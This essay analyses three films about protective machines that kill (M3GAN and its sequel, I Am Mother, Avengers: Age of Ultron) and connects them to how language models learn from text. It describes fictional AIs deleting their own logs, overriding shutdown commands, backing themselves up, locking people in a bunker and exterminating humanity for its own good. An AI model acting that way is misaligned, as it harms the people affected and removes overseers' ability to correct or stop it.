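# Guardian machines turned lethal in M3GAN, I Am Mother and Avengers: Age of Ultron

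## The three films and the plot they share

A guardian plot is a story in which a machine made to protect people harms people because of that purpose. Three films that premiered between 2015 and 2022 tell this story at different scales. The machine in *M3GAN* is made to protect one child, the one in *I Am Mother* the human species, and the one in *Avengers: Age of Ultron* the whole world, and all three kill. The films are fiction and are not evidence of how real AI systems behave. But people write a lot about them, and the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude learn from writing.

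Gerard Johnstone directed *M3GAN* (2022), which Akela Cooper wrote from a story she developed with the producer James Wan. Gemma, a roboticist at a Seattle toy company, takes in her eight-year-old niece Cady after a car crash kills the girl's parents, and gives her a prototype child-sized robot doll, M3GAN, as a companion. The doll kills a neighbour's dog that attacked Cady, then the neighbour, and later Gemma's boss and his assistant. A boy who bullied Cady is killed by a car while running away from the doll. Cady drives a screwdriver into the chip in the doll's head, but as she and Gemma leave the house, a camera in its smart-home system switches on and turns towards them.

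*I Am Mother* (2019) is an Australian film directed by Grant Sputore and written by Michael Lloyd Green. After humanity has been wiped out, a robot called Mother grows a girl, called Daughter, from a stored embryo and raises her in a bunker. As a teenager, Daughter lets in a wounded stranger, and gradually learns that Mother killed an earlier child for failing an examination, controls all the robots outside, and began the extinction itself. Daughter persuades Mother to leave the remaining embryos in her care and shoots the robot's body. Its mind survives elsewhere, tracks down the stranger and tells her that she has no further purpose.

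Joss Whedon wrote and directed *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015), Marvel Studios' second film about the Avengers, a team of superheroes. Two of them, the inventor Tony Stark and the scientist Bruce Banner, find an artificial intelligence inside a gem and secretly use it to finish Ultron, Stark's program for defending the planet. Robert Downey Jr., who plays Stark, compared the idea to a bouncer at the planet's rope. Ultron concludes that saving the Earth means getting rid of humanity, builds an army of robot bodies and lifts a city into the sky to drop it. It kills the commander of the base where it sets up its workshop, and Pietro Maximoff, a former ally of Ultron who has joined the Avengers, dies shielding one of the heroes from gunfire. The Avengers break up the city in the air. Vision, a second artificial being whose body Ultron had built for itself, destroys the last of the robots.

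### The five steps

All three stories share the same five elements. The mandate is the protective task somebody gives the machine, including its wording, who gave it and any limits. The protected party is whoever the mandate covers. The threat judgement is the machine's own decision about who or what endangers the protected party, and it leads to violence. Loss of human control begins when the people responsible for the machine can no longer stop or correct it. The outcome is who is alive at the end, whether the machine still runs, and whether anybody could switch it off.

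Much of what follows from a mandate depends on its wording, and for two of the films the best-known wordings come from people writing about the film. TV Tropes, a fan wiki of storytelling conventions, gives M3GAN's order as "protect Cady from physical and emotional harm". Kinolab's *M3GAN (2022)*, an entry in a database of film clips, similarly describes a scene 24 minutes in that presents the doll to Cady as a toy able to give physical and emotional care. The promotional synopsis in *M3GAN (2022)* on The Numbers, a box-office database, is vaguer and lists "protector" alongside friend, teacher and playmate.

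Mother's task is harder to pin down. *I Am Mother*, a page by Screenwest, the Western Australian funding body that supported the project, describes a kindly robot "designed to repopulate the earth". A second TV Tropes page describes a machine whose makers wanted it to value and protect humanity. Repopulating starts after the disaster, whereas protecting humanity should have meant preventing it. In Green's (2016) *I Am Mother*, a draft of the screenplay from February of that year, Mother tells Daughter that the aim is "to make a better human" and that people lacked the forethought to come up with it. On that account, the machine wrote at least part of its own mandate. The draft is three years older than the film, so the finished dialogue may differ.

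| Step | *M3GAN* | *I Am Mother* | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Protect Cady from physical and emotional harm. Gemma gives the order. | Protect humanity, or repopulate the Earth, depending on the account. The giver is unclear. | Defend the whole planet. Stark gives the task, with Banner's help. |
| Threat judgement | Whatever hurts Cady or comes between her and the doll: a dog, a bully, a neighbour, in the end Gemma. | Humanity as it is, which Mother expects to destroy itself; later, a child who fails the test. | Humanity, as the danger to the Earth. |
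| Violence | Four people and a dog die. | Mother causes the extinction and kills at least one child it has raised. | Ultron attempts an extinction and fails; a few named characters die. |
| Loss of human control | Gemma finds the doll's video logs corrupt or missing. The doll switches itself on during an attempt to shut it down. | No one is left in charge. One mind runs every robot, so wrecking one body changes little. | Ultron attacks its makers soon after it starts up, escapes and builds more bodies. |
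| Outcome | Cady destroys the chip; the camera hints that something survives. | Mother survives and lets Daughter raise the embryos. | The Avengers destroy Ultron's bodies and humanity survives. |

The table doesn't show the order in which each film reveals these steps. *M3GAN* and *Age of Ultron* present them roughly in sequence, so the audience watches a protector go wrong. In *I Am Mother*, most of the violence is over before the main story begins (in Green's draft, explosions rumble overhead while the robot wakes), and the audience learns about the threat judgement near the end. Until then, the film seems to be about a robot cleaning up after a human catastrophe.

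A guardian plot also requires the machine to kill because of its mandate to protect, and the films do not all meet this condition equally clearly. M3GAN starts to act more independently after the dog's attack causes a short circuit, so a hardware fault could be to blame. Ultron's mind comes from the gem as well as from Stark. One rough test is whether the victims would be the same without the mandate. M3GAN plainly targets the dog, the bully and the neighbour because of Cady. Gemma's boss and his assistant are less clear cases, since the doll kills them on its way out of the building after an attempt to shut it down. TV Tropes' *YMMV / M3GAN*, a page for fans' own interpretations, blames the order, on the grounds that the killings need not have happened if Gemma had spelled out what protecting Cady meant. Mother passes the test most easily, as its reason for the extinction is the good of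 the species.

*Domestic AI Is the New Monstrous Feminine*, a film-studies article, quotes a list of films about AI run amok that includes *Age of Ultron* and *M3GAN* alongside *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*. The list is some reason to think the resemblance is real, but neither it nor three films picked because they fit can show how common the plot is. Measuring that would require a sample of films drawn without regard to plot, including those in which a protective machine simply protects. Such machines appear even in the films discussed here. Vision fights for humanity in *Age of Ultron*, and Cady defeats M3GAN with the help of Bruce, an older robot that Gemma built at college and that harms nobody of its own accord.

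### Release and audience

*Age of Ultron* had by far the largest cinema audience. It opened in the United States on 1 May 2015 and took about $1.405 billion worldwide. *M3GAN* premiered in Los Angeles in December 2022, and Universal released it across the United States on 6 January 2023. According to The Numbers, it took $181.8 million worldwide, including $95.2 million in the United States and Canada, on a production budget of $12 million.

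*I Am Mother* hardly played in cinemas. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2019, and Netflix bought the American rights. On 7 June Netflix released it in several countries, including Australia, where the distributor had first planned a cinema run. Its box office is usually given as $643,593. The Numbers' *I Am Mother (2019)* gives only $263,452, but it lists only Russian and Lithuanian releases. LUMIERE, a database of European cinema admissions, records 37,943 tickets, 31,617 of them in Germany. At eight or nine euros a ticket, Germany alone would add about $300,000, so the higher total is more believable. Neither total includes Netflix viewers, who were presumably most of the audience.

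Takings are a poor guide to how much people write about a film. *M3GAN* earned roughly 280 times as much in cinemas as *I Am Mother*, but has only about four times as many reviews on Rotten Tomatoes (315 against 75).

### From film to training text

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. If it learns from text alone, it gets none of a film's pictures or sound, only what people have written down, which varies by source. Green's draft gives stage directions and dialogue, some of which may never have reached the screen. Subtitles and transcripts keep the speech and drop most of the action. Scraps from the Loft's *M3GAN 2.0 (2025)*, for example, prints the dialogue of the 2025 sequel beneath a plot summary. A synopsis condenses two hours into a paragraph. A review may dwell on a single moment, as Rife (2023) does in *M3gan movie review* with a teacher who mistakes the doll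 for a second girl in the back of a car and jumps when its head turns. Developers of language models download very large numbers of web pages, remove duplicates and junk, and combine the rest with books and other material. The result is a corpus, a body of text collected for training or study.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The standard penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that fragment. In the text "M3GAN must protect Cady", if the model gave "Cady" a probability of one half, the penalty is −ln 0.5, or about 0.7; if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty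 is about 4.6. Over an enormous number of fragments, this trains the model to pick up any regularity that helps prediction, which can include what usually happens next in a story about a robot guardian. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a set manner and rules. Typically, the model first learns to imitate example answers, and further training favours the kind of answer that human raters or other models rate highly.

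Misalignment is when an AI system acts on aims its makers or users did not want. M3GAN is a fictional example. Gemma wanted it to keep a child safe, but it killed several people. Some researchers suspect that stories like this could contribute to real misalignment, since a model that learns from text about dangerous AI might pick up the behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have begun to test this.

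One question is how these films differ from the Cold War films about protective machines, to which they owe an obvious debt. The Writing Studio's *M3GAN*, an article about Cooper's screenplay, describes the premise as the haunted-doll film *Annabelle* crossed with *The Terminator* (1984). Film Colossus' *M3GAN explained*, a commentary on the film's meaning, develops the comparison with *The Terminator*. Skynet, the computer behind the war in that film, was supposed to defend a country, while M3GAN is supposed to defend Cady, and both reason their way to killing. If that is right, the main change is that the machine protects a smaller party, and it is not obvious that this makes for a different story.

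People had been writing about Skynet for three decades before *Avengers: Age of Ultron* came out, so a model trained on that writing would learn the outline of a guardian plot without *M3GAN*. The three films could still add something to training data if they put the plot in new settings, such as a family home where the machine is a toy, or if the writing about them describes the machine's reasons differently.

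## M3GAN: an order to protect one child

The makers of *M3GAN* had a killer doll before they had a reason for it to kill. In The Writing Studio's article, Wan recalls a conversation at Atomic Monster, his production company, about how few killer-doll films there were. People assumed he made them, he said, but none of his dolls had ever killed anyone, because in his films a demon or some other force works through the doll. One of his executives had also been in an American Girl doll shop and wondered what would happen if one of the dolls were a murderer. Cooper tells that story in the Los Angeles Times' *The writer behind ‘M3GAN’ on its bonkers horror* (2023), an interview in which she also gives the company's pitch: *Child's Play*, the 1988 film about the doll Chucky, meets *Chopping Mall*, a 1986 film about security robots that turn murderous. The company wanted artificial intelligence and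 nothing supernatural, as she told Mendelson, in *‘M3GAN’ Screenwriter Akela Cooper Says She Hopes Her Killer Doll Success Can …*

Cooper added the family. Her sister had once asked her to take in two small children if their parents died, and the idea alarmed her, so she wrote about an aunt who gets custody of her orphaned niece and hands the girl's care over to a machine. She says in Creative Screenwriting's *If Something Is Broken, You Throw It Away. You Don’t Fix It* that she finished a first draft in four to six weeks and got advice on how the doll might work from a woman with a technical background. Warner Bros. turned the project down because it already had *Annabelle*, and Wan took it to the producer Jason Blum. The director, Johnstone, was a new father who worried about phones and tablets and wanted to make a morality tale about parenting.

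### The pairing and the order

When Gemma pairs the doll with Cady, she tells her that M3GAN will recognise her as its "primary user", asks her to keep her fingers in place and say her name, and adds: "She's yours and yours alone." Gemma then gives M3GAN its order: "Your goal is to protect Cady from harm, both physical and emotional." Both passages appear in Movie Quotes and More's *Megan Movie Quotes*, a page of selected dialogue. TV Tropes has a shorter wording with the same substance. Cooper's paraphrase in The Writing Studio's article does not quite match, since she has Gemma telling M3GAN to protect Cady "at all costs", which would come close to permitting violence. In the quoted line, Gemma doesn't give that permission, but she doesn't rule violence out either.

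On the quotations page, the order comes right after a conversation about death. M3GAN defines death as the permanent end of all vital functions, and Gemma replies that everything dies and they shouldn't make a big deal of it. When M3GAN asks whether it will die too, Gemma drops the subject. So when M3GAN gets the order, it knows what death is, but nobody has told it why killing is wrong.

The order doesn't define harm. Physical harm is fairly easy to interpret, but emotional harm could cover almost anything that happens to a girl who has just lost both parents. Cady tells M3GAN that she wakes up every day in a strange house and remembers that they are dead. Much of that pain is grief, which a sensible guardian would help her through rather than try to remove. The order also sets no threshold, so M3GAN has to decide how serious and how likely a harm must be before it acts.

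The order also leaves out other people. In the Scraps from the Loft transcript of *M3GAN 2.0*, the doll apologises to Gemma's colleague Cole for strangling him. It explains that its programming let it count only principles related to its primary user, so it could not see him or their colleague Tess as "consequential". In effect, the doll scores an action by how much harm it spares Cady and gives no weight to harm to anyone else. Killing a neighbour to spare Cady one more unpleasant scene therefore scores better than putting up with the scene.

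Including emotional harm also gives M3GAN a reason to prevent its own removal, which Gemma doesn't foresee. As Cady grows attached to the doll, losing it becomes one of the things that would hurt her. Lydia, Cady's therapist, comes close to predicting this when she warns Gemma that Cady may start to see the toy as her primary caregiver, and asks how a child can grow up with a toy that is impossible to let go of. By then, M3GAN has accused Lydia of making Cady cry. When Lydia says she didn't intend to, the doll answers, "And yet, that's what happened." M3GAN judges people only by results, so it can mistake a therapist for an enemy.

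M3GAN lacks the parental controls that tablets and games consoles usually have. Gemma can switch the doll off, but she can't otherwise limit what it does for its primary user, eight-year-old Cady. This fits her sales presentation, in which she claims that parents spend seventy-eight per cent of their time repeating the same basic instructions and that M3GAN will do it for them. Tess objects that she thought they were making a tool to support parents, not replace them, and that the team ought to know if Gemma is spending less time with her child, to which Gemma replies that Cady isn't her child.

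### From the dog to Gemma

The threat to Cady is clearest at the start, when Dewey, the dog that belongs to Gemma's neighbour Celia, attacks her and the doll in the front yard. The danger continues after the attack because the dog lives next door, and fans on TV Tropes point out that Celia doesn't seem concerned that it has injured a child. A human guardian might complain or call the authorities, but M3GAN kills the dog.

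Brandon, the next to die, has also attacked Cady and the doll, so the threat is again real. M3GAN tells him that he needs to learn good manners (a line listed in Lola Lambchops' *The Best M3GAN Movie Quotes*), rips off his ear and says that this is the part where he runs. Cady is safe once he runs, but M3GAN chases him anyway until he falls down a hill onto a road, where a car kills him. The doll doesn't strike the fatal blow, but in the sequel Gemma holds it responsible for "murdering four people and a dog", a total that must include Brandon.

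Celia harasses Gemma and Cady about her missing dog. She may well have upset Cady, but she hasn't hurt her. M3GAN created this new threat by killing the dog to protect Cady. The following night, M3GAN confronts Celia, shoots her with a nail gun and sprays her with insecticide until she dies.

Up to this point, everyone M3GAN attacks has at least made Cady's life worse. This changes after Gemma becomes suspicious, switches the doll off and takes it to the laboratory. Cady is distraught without it and slaps her aunt. Gemma apologises for neglecting her and explains that M3GAN distracts her from her loss but can't help her cope with it. M3GAN is now at risk of losing its place beside Cady, but Cady herself is not in danger. Gemma, Tess and Cole decide to destroy the doll. M3GAN nearly hangs Cole and sets off an explosion that knocks him and Tess out.

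On its way out of the building, M3GAN kills Gemma's boss, David, and his assistant, Kurt, in a lift. Neither man threatens Cady, and David doesn't threaten the doll either, since he expects it to make the company's fortune and its investors have just approved the launch. M3GAN stages the deaths as a murder and suicide, so it evidently expects trouble if people find out. Covering up the killings is compatible with protecting Cady, because M3GAN can't protect her if it is destroyed, but the connection to her safety is now very indirect.

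M3GAN then steals a car, drives to Gemma's house and insists on becoming Cady's only caretaker. M3GAN threatens to tear out Gemma's tongue and put her in a wheelchair, as Gemma recalls in the sequel. Few things could do Cady more emotional harm than seeing that happen to her aunt, though one could argue that the order also requires protecting Cady from Gemma, who works too much, avoids talking about grief and wants to take away a companion the child loves.

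Cooper told Mendelson that she built the story towards this confrontation because she wanted the child to have to choose. Cady chooses Gemma and uses Bruce, the older robot, to tear M3GAN in half. What remains of the doll calls Cady ungrateful and attacks her, now treating the child it was ordered to protect as a threat.

The filmmakers' decisions, some of them commercial, helped determine how many people die in M3GAN, so the exact list of victims should not be read as a consequence of the order. Cooper told the Los Angeles Times that her script had a higher body count and that Wan asked her to spare a couple of characters because he liked them. The production later reshot scenes to get a PG-13 rating, which lets teenagers in without an adult. According to JoBlo's *M3GAN screenwriter wants to see an unrated cut of the film*, Johnstone finds the milder scenes more troubling than the ones they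 replaced, while Cooper preferred the bloodier version.

### A literal order or a damaged machine

Gemma finds out that one of her own programming decisions drives M3GAN's worst actions. Cooper says in The Writing Studio's article that this "was a request from James". She thinks it makes things worse for Gemma and more heartbreaking, because the doll takes the order literally. When Creative Screenwriting asked what drives M3GAN, Cooper answered "Her programming" and added that there was a sympathetic angle.

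Looper's *The Ending Of M3GAN Explained* connects this with the paperclip problem, a philosophers' thought experiment about a very capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses everything it can reach to do so, whatever the damage. In the sequel Christian, a campaigner against AI, makes the same comparison. He calls it instrumental convergence, not quite accurately, since that term refers to the idea that machines with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Instrumental convergence fits M3GAN better than the paperclip problem does, since the doll resists being shut down so that it can keep looking after Cady.

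Some plot summaries put the weight on the short circuit after the dog's attack. On this account M3GAN kills because something broke.

Whether the order or the short circuit is to blame matters for the dolls that Gemma's company hopes to sell. If the order is to blame, every doll with the same order is dangerous, even if it is undamaged, and the fault lies with the person who wrote it. If the short circuit is to blame, an undamaged doll would be safe. Gemma would still have failed as an engineer, because she built a guardian that a dog can break and didn't notice the damage, but a repair would solve the problem without changing the order.

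The sequence of events doesn't show whether M3GAN starts killing because of the damage from the dog or to protect Cady. M3GAN kills nobody before the dog's attack, but that attack both damages the doll and is the first serious threat to Cady in its presence.

The sequel is more helpful. M3GAN's program has survived outside the damaged body, in Gemma's smart home, and two years later it still tells Cady that she is the only thing that matters to it. Cady replies that this is how Gemma programmed it. The characters argue at length about the killings but never mention the short circuit. This isn't conclusive, since a copy could carry over whatever the damage changed, and a sequel can reinterpret the earlier film. Still, it agrees with what Cooper said, and together they make the literal order the better explanation.

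The sequel's characters disagree about what went wrong. Gemma calls M3GAN "a program that misread its objective", but M3GAN later says that it did what Gemma had programmed it to do, which would put the fault in the order itself. In a synopsis reproduced by The Writing Studio, M3GAN may be seeing "threats" that do not exist, an error of judgement that could happen even under a well-written order. The Conversation's *M3gan review an animatronic doll is out to destroy the nuclear family* describes the doll as exceeding its programming and set on becoming Cady's sole guardian. Fans on TV Tropes divide the blame among Gemma's negligence, the irresponsibility of the other adults and bad luck.

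Neither the order nor the short circuit explains the last act. A doll that followed the order literally would never attack Cady, and a short circuit is unlikely to explain jealousy. The order doesn't explain the dance in the middle of the violence either. The dance was Johnstone's idea; Cooper says she wrote the killing spree without one. The order explains the first three deaths reasonably well, and the short circuit may explain why they start when they do. After that M3GAN behaves like a rival for custody, probably because a horror film needs a villain for its finale.

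Inverse's *Bulletproof Nothing to Lose* offers another explanation, half-jokingly blaming the murders on capitalism and rushed production. One of its interviewees, Arkin, cites the precautionary principle, the idea that developers should understand what a new technology will do before they release it. Gemma tests her prototype on a grieving child while the company prepares to launch it, so she fails that standard whichever account of the killings is right.

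### How control fails

After Celia's death, Gemma tries to check M3GAN's video logs and finds the files corrupted or deleted. The only record of what the doll did is stored in the doll, which has a strong motive to destroy it. An investigator would want a copy that M3GAN couldn't reach, but Gemma hasn't made one.

Switching M3GAN off works once, when Gemma takes the doll to the laboratory, but M3GAN switches itself back on while Tess and Cole are trying to shut it down for good. In the final fight, Cady gives the spoken shutdown command. M3GAN replies that this won't work any more because "I have a new primary user now: me," according to Creepy Catalog's collection of lines from the film. The command depends on who the primary user is, and M3GAN was able to reassign that role, so Gemma's off switch worked only while the doll allowed it.

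Stabbing the chip stops M3GAN's body, but a smart-home device lights up in the last shot. Inverse's *M3GAN ending explained* interpreted this as a hint that M3GAN might live on in Gemma's household gadgets, and the sequel confirms it. The doll had backed itself up, although Gemma and her colleagues believed they had wiped everything.

Kurt, who had been stealing company data, had told Christian's group about M3GAN, and the group obtained the robot's files. Even if Gemma had found the backup, the design would have survived on someone else's computer.

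### The doll as protector in *M3GAN 2.0*

Johnstone wrote and directed *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) from a story he developed with Cooper. Gemma now campaigns for AI regulation with Christian. AMELIA, a military android built from the stolen design, has apparently escaped its operators, and M3GAN offers to help stop AMELIA in return for a body. Gemma asks why M3GAN would want to help after what she did to it. M3GAN answers that, unlike her, it doesn't have the luxury of free will. It says that she programmed it to protect someone and that it intends to do so.

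The bunker scene in the second film is the most revealing example in either film of how M3GAN interprets its order to protect Cady, though nobody dies in it. M3GAN has secretly built an underground bunker and stocked it with food, clothes and a copy of Cady's bedroom. Once Cady, Gemma, Cole and Tess are inside, it shuts them in because it has run through every scenario and sees no future for them above ground. Gemma calls the place a prison. When Cady asks who will protect everyone else, M3GAN says that other people are not its concern. It doesn't want to hurt anyone here, and its reasoning is much calmer than in the first film, but it still cares only about protecting Cady and gives the humans no say in how to keep her safe.

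Cady then asks M3GAN to help, not because of its programming but because "it's the right thing to do". Her argument persuades the others, who outvote Gemma, and the group builds M3GAN a new body. Gemma adds a hardwired behaviour inhibitor, which limits M3GAN only "as it applies to murdering people". The inhibitor blocks one kind of action but doesn't change M3GAN's goal. This is a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't trust themselves to write a better order, but M3GAN complains that it can't fight back, and blames the chip when AMELIA kidnaps Cady.

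M3GAN also revises its idea of protection. It tells Gemma that its biggest mistake was not seeing that the best way to protect Cady was to give her the tools to protect herself. Gemma suggests that the biggest mistake was the murders. M3GAN replies that it was a child at the time, doing what it thought was right, and then says it was doing what Gemma had programmed it to do. The film never makes clear which of these explanations M3GAN believes.

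Christian turns out to have been controlling AMELIA to frighten governments into getting rid of AI, so the character in the sequel who kills to protect humanity is a man. AMELIA later becomes independent and tries to merge with an older, imprisoned AI that M3GAN believes would destroy all life. M3GAN stays behind to stop them, using an electromagnetic charge that Gemma had hidden in its arm as a precaution. It tells Gemma and Cady, "I'm not doing it because I have to. I'm doing it because it's right." Gemma sets off the charge, so this time a human controls the switch, with M3GAN's consent.

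The scene can't show that M3GAN's motive has changed. If the other AI would kill everyone, it would kill Cady too, so a doll that cared only about Cady would make the same sacrifice. The audience has only M3GAN's word that it has changed, and M3GAN has lied before. The sacrifice is also less complete than it looks, since Gemma finds another backup on her computer in the closing scene.

Audiences were much less interested in the reformed doll than they had been in the killer. *M3GAN 2.0* took $39.1 million worldwide, roughly a fifth of the first film's takings, on a budget of between $15 million and $25 million. It opened to $10.2 million in the United States and Canada, about a third of the original's opening weekend. On Rotten Tomatoes, 57 per cent of reviews were favourable. Blum, who produced both films, said afterwards that the makers had treated the character like Superman and thought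 they could do anything with her, including change the genre, move to a summer release and "turn her from a bad guy into a good guy". The sequel is an action film and opened on the same weekend as *F1*, a racing drama with Brad Pitt, so it's hard to say how much the doll's reform contributed to the fall in takings. People who saw the sequel seem to have had no great objection to it. Audiences polled by CinemaScore as they left gave it a B+, compared with a B for the original.

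### Disagreements about what the films mean

In *M3GAN 2.0*, an essay on a medical-ethics blog, Williams, Kearns and Owens (2025) treat the sequel as a case study in beneficence and nonmaleficence, the duties to do good and to avoid doing harm. They see the first film as being about an overzealous attempt to protect Cady, and the sequel as being about the doll learning to protect humanity while harming as few people as possible. Their terms suit the first film well, since Gemma tells M3GAN to do good to one person but gives it no duty to avoid harming anyone else.

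They are more hopeful about the sequel than its story warrants. They admire Gemma's change from distrust of AI to optimism, and the idea that humans and AI should "co-evolve", each influencing how the other develops. But she changes her mind because one fictional machine sacrifices itself. In their summary, they name AMELIA as the villain and don't mention Christian, the campaigner for AI regulation who is behind the plot. The omission matters because they also argue that such films can help the public discuss regulation, and a viewer could easily come away from this one suspicious of the people who ask for it. They leave open whether audiences talked more about policy after seeing either film.

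Eden (2024), in *A Sentimental Android?*, accepts that fear of technology is a theme of *M3GAN* but ranks it last, behind anxiety about how women behave and anxiety about corporations and consumer culture. In his reading, the doll stands for an ideal of femininity that suits neoliberalism, the political philosophy of free markets and a small state. This ideal woman is independent, self-controlled, polished and always working on herself, and the women around M3GAN have to become like her or die. Once the doll has passed its values on, the film makes it ugly so that viewers move their sympathy to Gemma, who can now be successful and a mother. On this account, the doll turns violent because its role in the story is over, so it doesn't matter whether the order or the short circuit caused the violence.

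Some of the production history supports him. Atomic Monster supplied the killer doll, but the story Cooper built around it is about a career woman who suddenly has to be a mother. Yet the lesson she draws in the Los Angeles Times interview is that "you can't pawn off human beings" onto technology. Johnstone talks about parents and screens, and Wan about devices that turn on the people who rely on them. Eden knows that he is contradicting the filmmakers and doesn't regard their intentions as decisive. His ranking is harder to defend against the plot, because much of it depends on a badly specified order that a story purely about femininity wouldn't need.

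An essay in Strange Horizons, a science-fiction magazine, takes almost the opposite view. The reviewer saw the film shortly after a run of computer-science exams and expected trash, but found it one of the most coherent treatments of real AI issues in mass entertainment. The reviewer was also struck by how believable the engineers sound. Tess, for example, describes the doll's spontaneous replies as "a curated word salad plucked from a sea of data", an unflattering but roughly accurate account of how a language model produces text.

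*Domestic AI Is the New Monstrous Feminine* sits between them. It keeps gender at the centre, borrowing film theory's term for the ways horror makes women monstrous, but it also treats M3GAN as a particular kind of AI, a household machine with a theory of mind. That means the doll can understand people's mental states and predict what they'll do. Gemma is thrilled that it can care for Cady emotionally, and then it becomes obsessed with its primary mission of keeping Cady safe. On this reading, the skill that makes M3GAN a good carer also makes it dangerous. Eden would put less weight on the technology, but he too thinks that for most of the film M3GAN is trying to do good.

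## I Am Mother: humanity killed in order to be improved

M3GAN's order covers only Cady, which largely explains why the doll kills other people. That explanation doesn't work for Mother, whose task is to care for the whole species, including the people it kills.

Sputore and Green started with the child and added the rest later. According to the website Australasian Cinema, they met at the Palm Springs film festival and wrote a western together that found no backers. In *Interview with Director Grant Sputore and Stars Clara Rugaard and Hilary Swank* (Reed, 2019), Sputore says he then had the idea of a child raised by a robot and wondered what the robot would teach. In *Sundance 2019 Interview* (Wixson, 2019), he says his friends were having children, and he was asking himself whether he could raise a good child and what a good child was. He thought that anyone who builds a machine that makes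 its own decisions faces much the same problem.

Sputore told Lines (2019), in *Interview with I AM MOTHER Director Grant Sputore*, that the outline took a few days and the script about a year, over four or five drafts. Under its original title, *Mother*, the script appeared on the 2016 Black List, a survey of film executives' favourite unproduced screenplays. Sputore thinks this persuaded Hilary Swank, who plays the stranger, to take two beginners seriously. Public funding followed in May 2017, according to *Grant Sputore to make his feature film debut with sci-fi thriller Mother* (2017), a press release from Screen Australia, the national funding agency. The production moved from Western Australia to Adelaide because it needed more studio space. Weta Workshop, a New Zealand effects company, built Mother as a 42-kilogram suit for the performer Luke Hawker, and Rose Byrne recorded the voice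 after filming.

Mother's plan to rebuild the world wasn't in the story from the start. In the first draft, Daughter already had a brother to confide in, Sputore told Pearson (2019) in *‘I Am Mother’ Director Grant Sputore on Creating That Amazing Robot*. The world outside the bunker also changed, because one version looked too much like *Mad Max* and another too much like *I Am Legend*. The writers settled on its design only when they decided that Mother was restarting the planet, so the scale of her project comes partly from the two writers' effort to avoid copying other films.

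### Mother's argument

Mother explains itself near the end, when Daughter comes back to the bunker. Put into numbered steps, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Human life has the highest value, and Mother's task is to care for it.
2. Left to themselves, humans will destroy themselves.
3. Humans raised with better ethics would not.
4. So Mother may replace the humans now alive with better-raised ones.

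Mother predicts that humans will destroy themselves but offers little to support this. In Green's draft, Mother simply tells Daughter that the failure of her species was "inevitable". Most of what Daughter knows about human self-destruction also comes from Mother, who told her when she was small that there had been other children "before the wars". But the best evidence that people would wipe themselves out is the extinction, which Mother itself began.

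Humans have fought wars for thousands of years without dying out, so a pessimist who cites real wars to argue that humanity would die out also has to point to something newer and worse. Mother isn't an impartial judge of this, since in the draft it adds that eventually it "would have been alone".

Even if the prediction is right, Mother doesn't need to kill anyone to save the species, because the bunker already does that. It holds 63,000 embryos, and Mother tells Daughter in the draft that it was designed as a fail-safe, to switch on in case of human extinction. Mother could have waited and raised the embryos only if people destroyed themselves. Killing everyone first helps only if people would have ruined the planet or the bunker while destroying themselves. Mother may believe that, but never argues for it. The plan also guarantees the deaths of people who might otherwise have survived.

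The belief in better-raised humans causes a different problem. If upbringing makes the difference, Mother could have raised the children of the people already alive, or run very good schools. If inherited character makes the difference, the embryos presumably share the fault, because they come from the same population. Neither answer gives Mother a reason to kill the adults, unless it also thinks they would spoil or overrun whatever it built. Mother has also raised three children at most, one at a time, while wars happen between large groups, so one well-behaved girl in a bunker is weak evidence of how 63,000 people would get on.

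The meaning of "humanity" changes between the prediction and the conclusion. In the first step, caring for human life sounds like caring for people. In the second, the species is in danger, and a species can outlive all its present members. By the fourth, Mother only has to preserve the species. A football club can also survive a change of all its players, but a bodyguard hired to protect the club would not have done the job by killing the players and signing better ones.

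When Mother warns her about the threat posed by the stranger "and her kind", Daughter notices the distinction and asks, "You mean my kind?" Mother answers that Daughter is nothing like the stranger and is "superior in every way". The robot that later visits the stranger calls her the last of "an outmoded breed". Once a living person can stop counting as part of humanity for being a poor example of it, a machine that protects humanity doesn't have to protect anyone in particular, not even the children in the bunker.

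Philosophers debate a milder form of this idea called replaceability, the view that creating a new happy life can make up for ending another. People who think of value as a total find this view hard to avoid, while people who think each person has a claim of their own reject it. Mother goes further by counting the new lives as worth more than the old ones. An order to protect every person now alive would have ruled out her plan, but it might not have ruled out locking everybody up for their own safety, as M3GAN tries to do in the sequel.

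Sputore described Mother to Reed as "a robot that loves humanity". He meant this as a reply to films in which machines kill people because they see them as a threat to their existence. He is right that Mother isn't acting in self-defence, and most of what the audience sees it do is kind. It feeds a baby, folds paper animals, and sits on a small girl's bed when she is lonely. It is also patient. In the draft, when Daughter asks why it has raised only one child, Mother says that mothers need time to learn. But Mother can love humanity and still exterminate people only because it no longer loves the people themselves.

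### Lessons, an exam and a missing child

Sputore and Green present most of this argument early in the film, as schoolwork. In one lesson Mother describes a doctor whose five patients will die without organ transplants. A man comes in who will also die unless the doctor treats him, and his organs match all five patients. Mother then cites the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, whose fundamental axiom, it says, obliges a person to "minimize the pain to the greatest number possible". *The Artistic Pro-Life Theme in Netflix’s I Am Mother* (Travis, 2019) quotes the dialogue from the finished film.

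Bentham actually wrote about the greatest happiness of the greatest number. The film's wording may just be a paraphrase, but the two rules differ on whether killing everyone could be right. Killing everyone quickly would satisfy a rule about minimising pain, because a dead planet has no pain in it, whereas a rule about happiness requires at least that somebody be alive to be happy.

Mother then makes Daughter both the doctor and the only organ match. Daughter wants to know whether the five patients are honest or hardworking, since she might be dying for murderers. Mother asks whether she doesn't feel that every human has intrinsic value and an equal right to life and happiness. Daughter replies that she did last month, when Mother was teaching Kant. Mother seems at first to be defending equal worth against a slightly callous teenager, but on a second viewing Daughter has reached the view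 Mother has already acted on, that the worth of a life depends on what sort of person is living it.

Sputore chose this puzzle over the better-known trolley problem partly because it seemed "better connected to the actions within this film". The connection is looser than that suggests, because the doctor would let one man die, whereas Mother kills. The five patients are also already in danger, while the embryos are safe in their freezers and would have stayed there.

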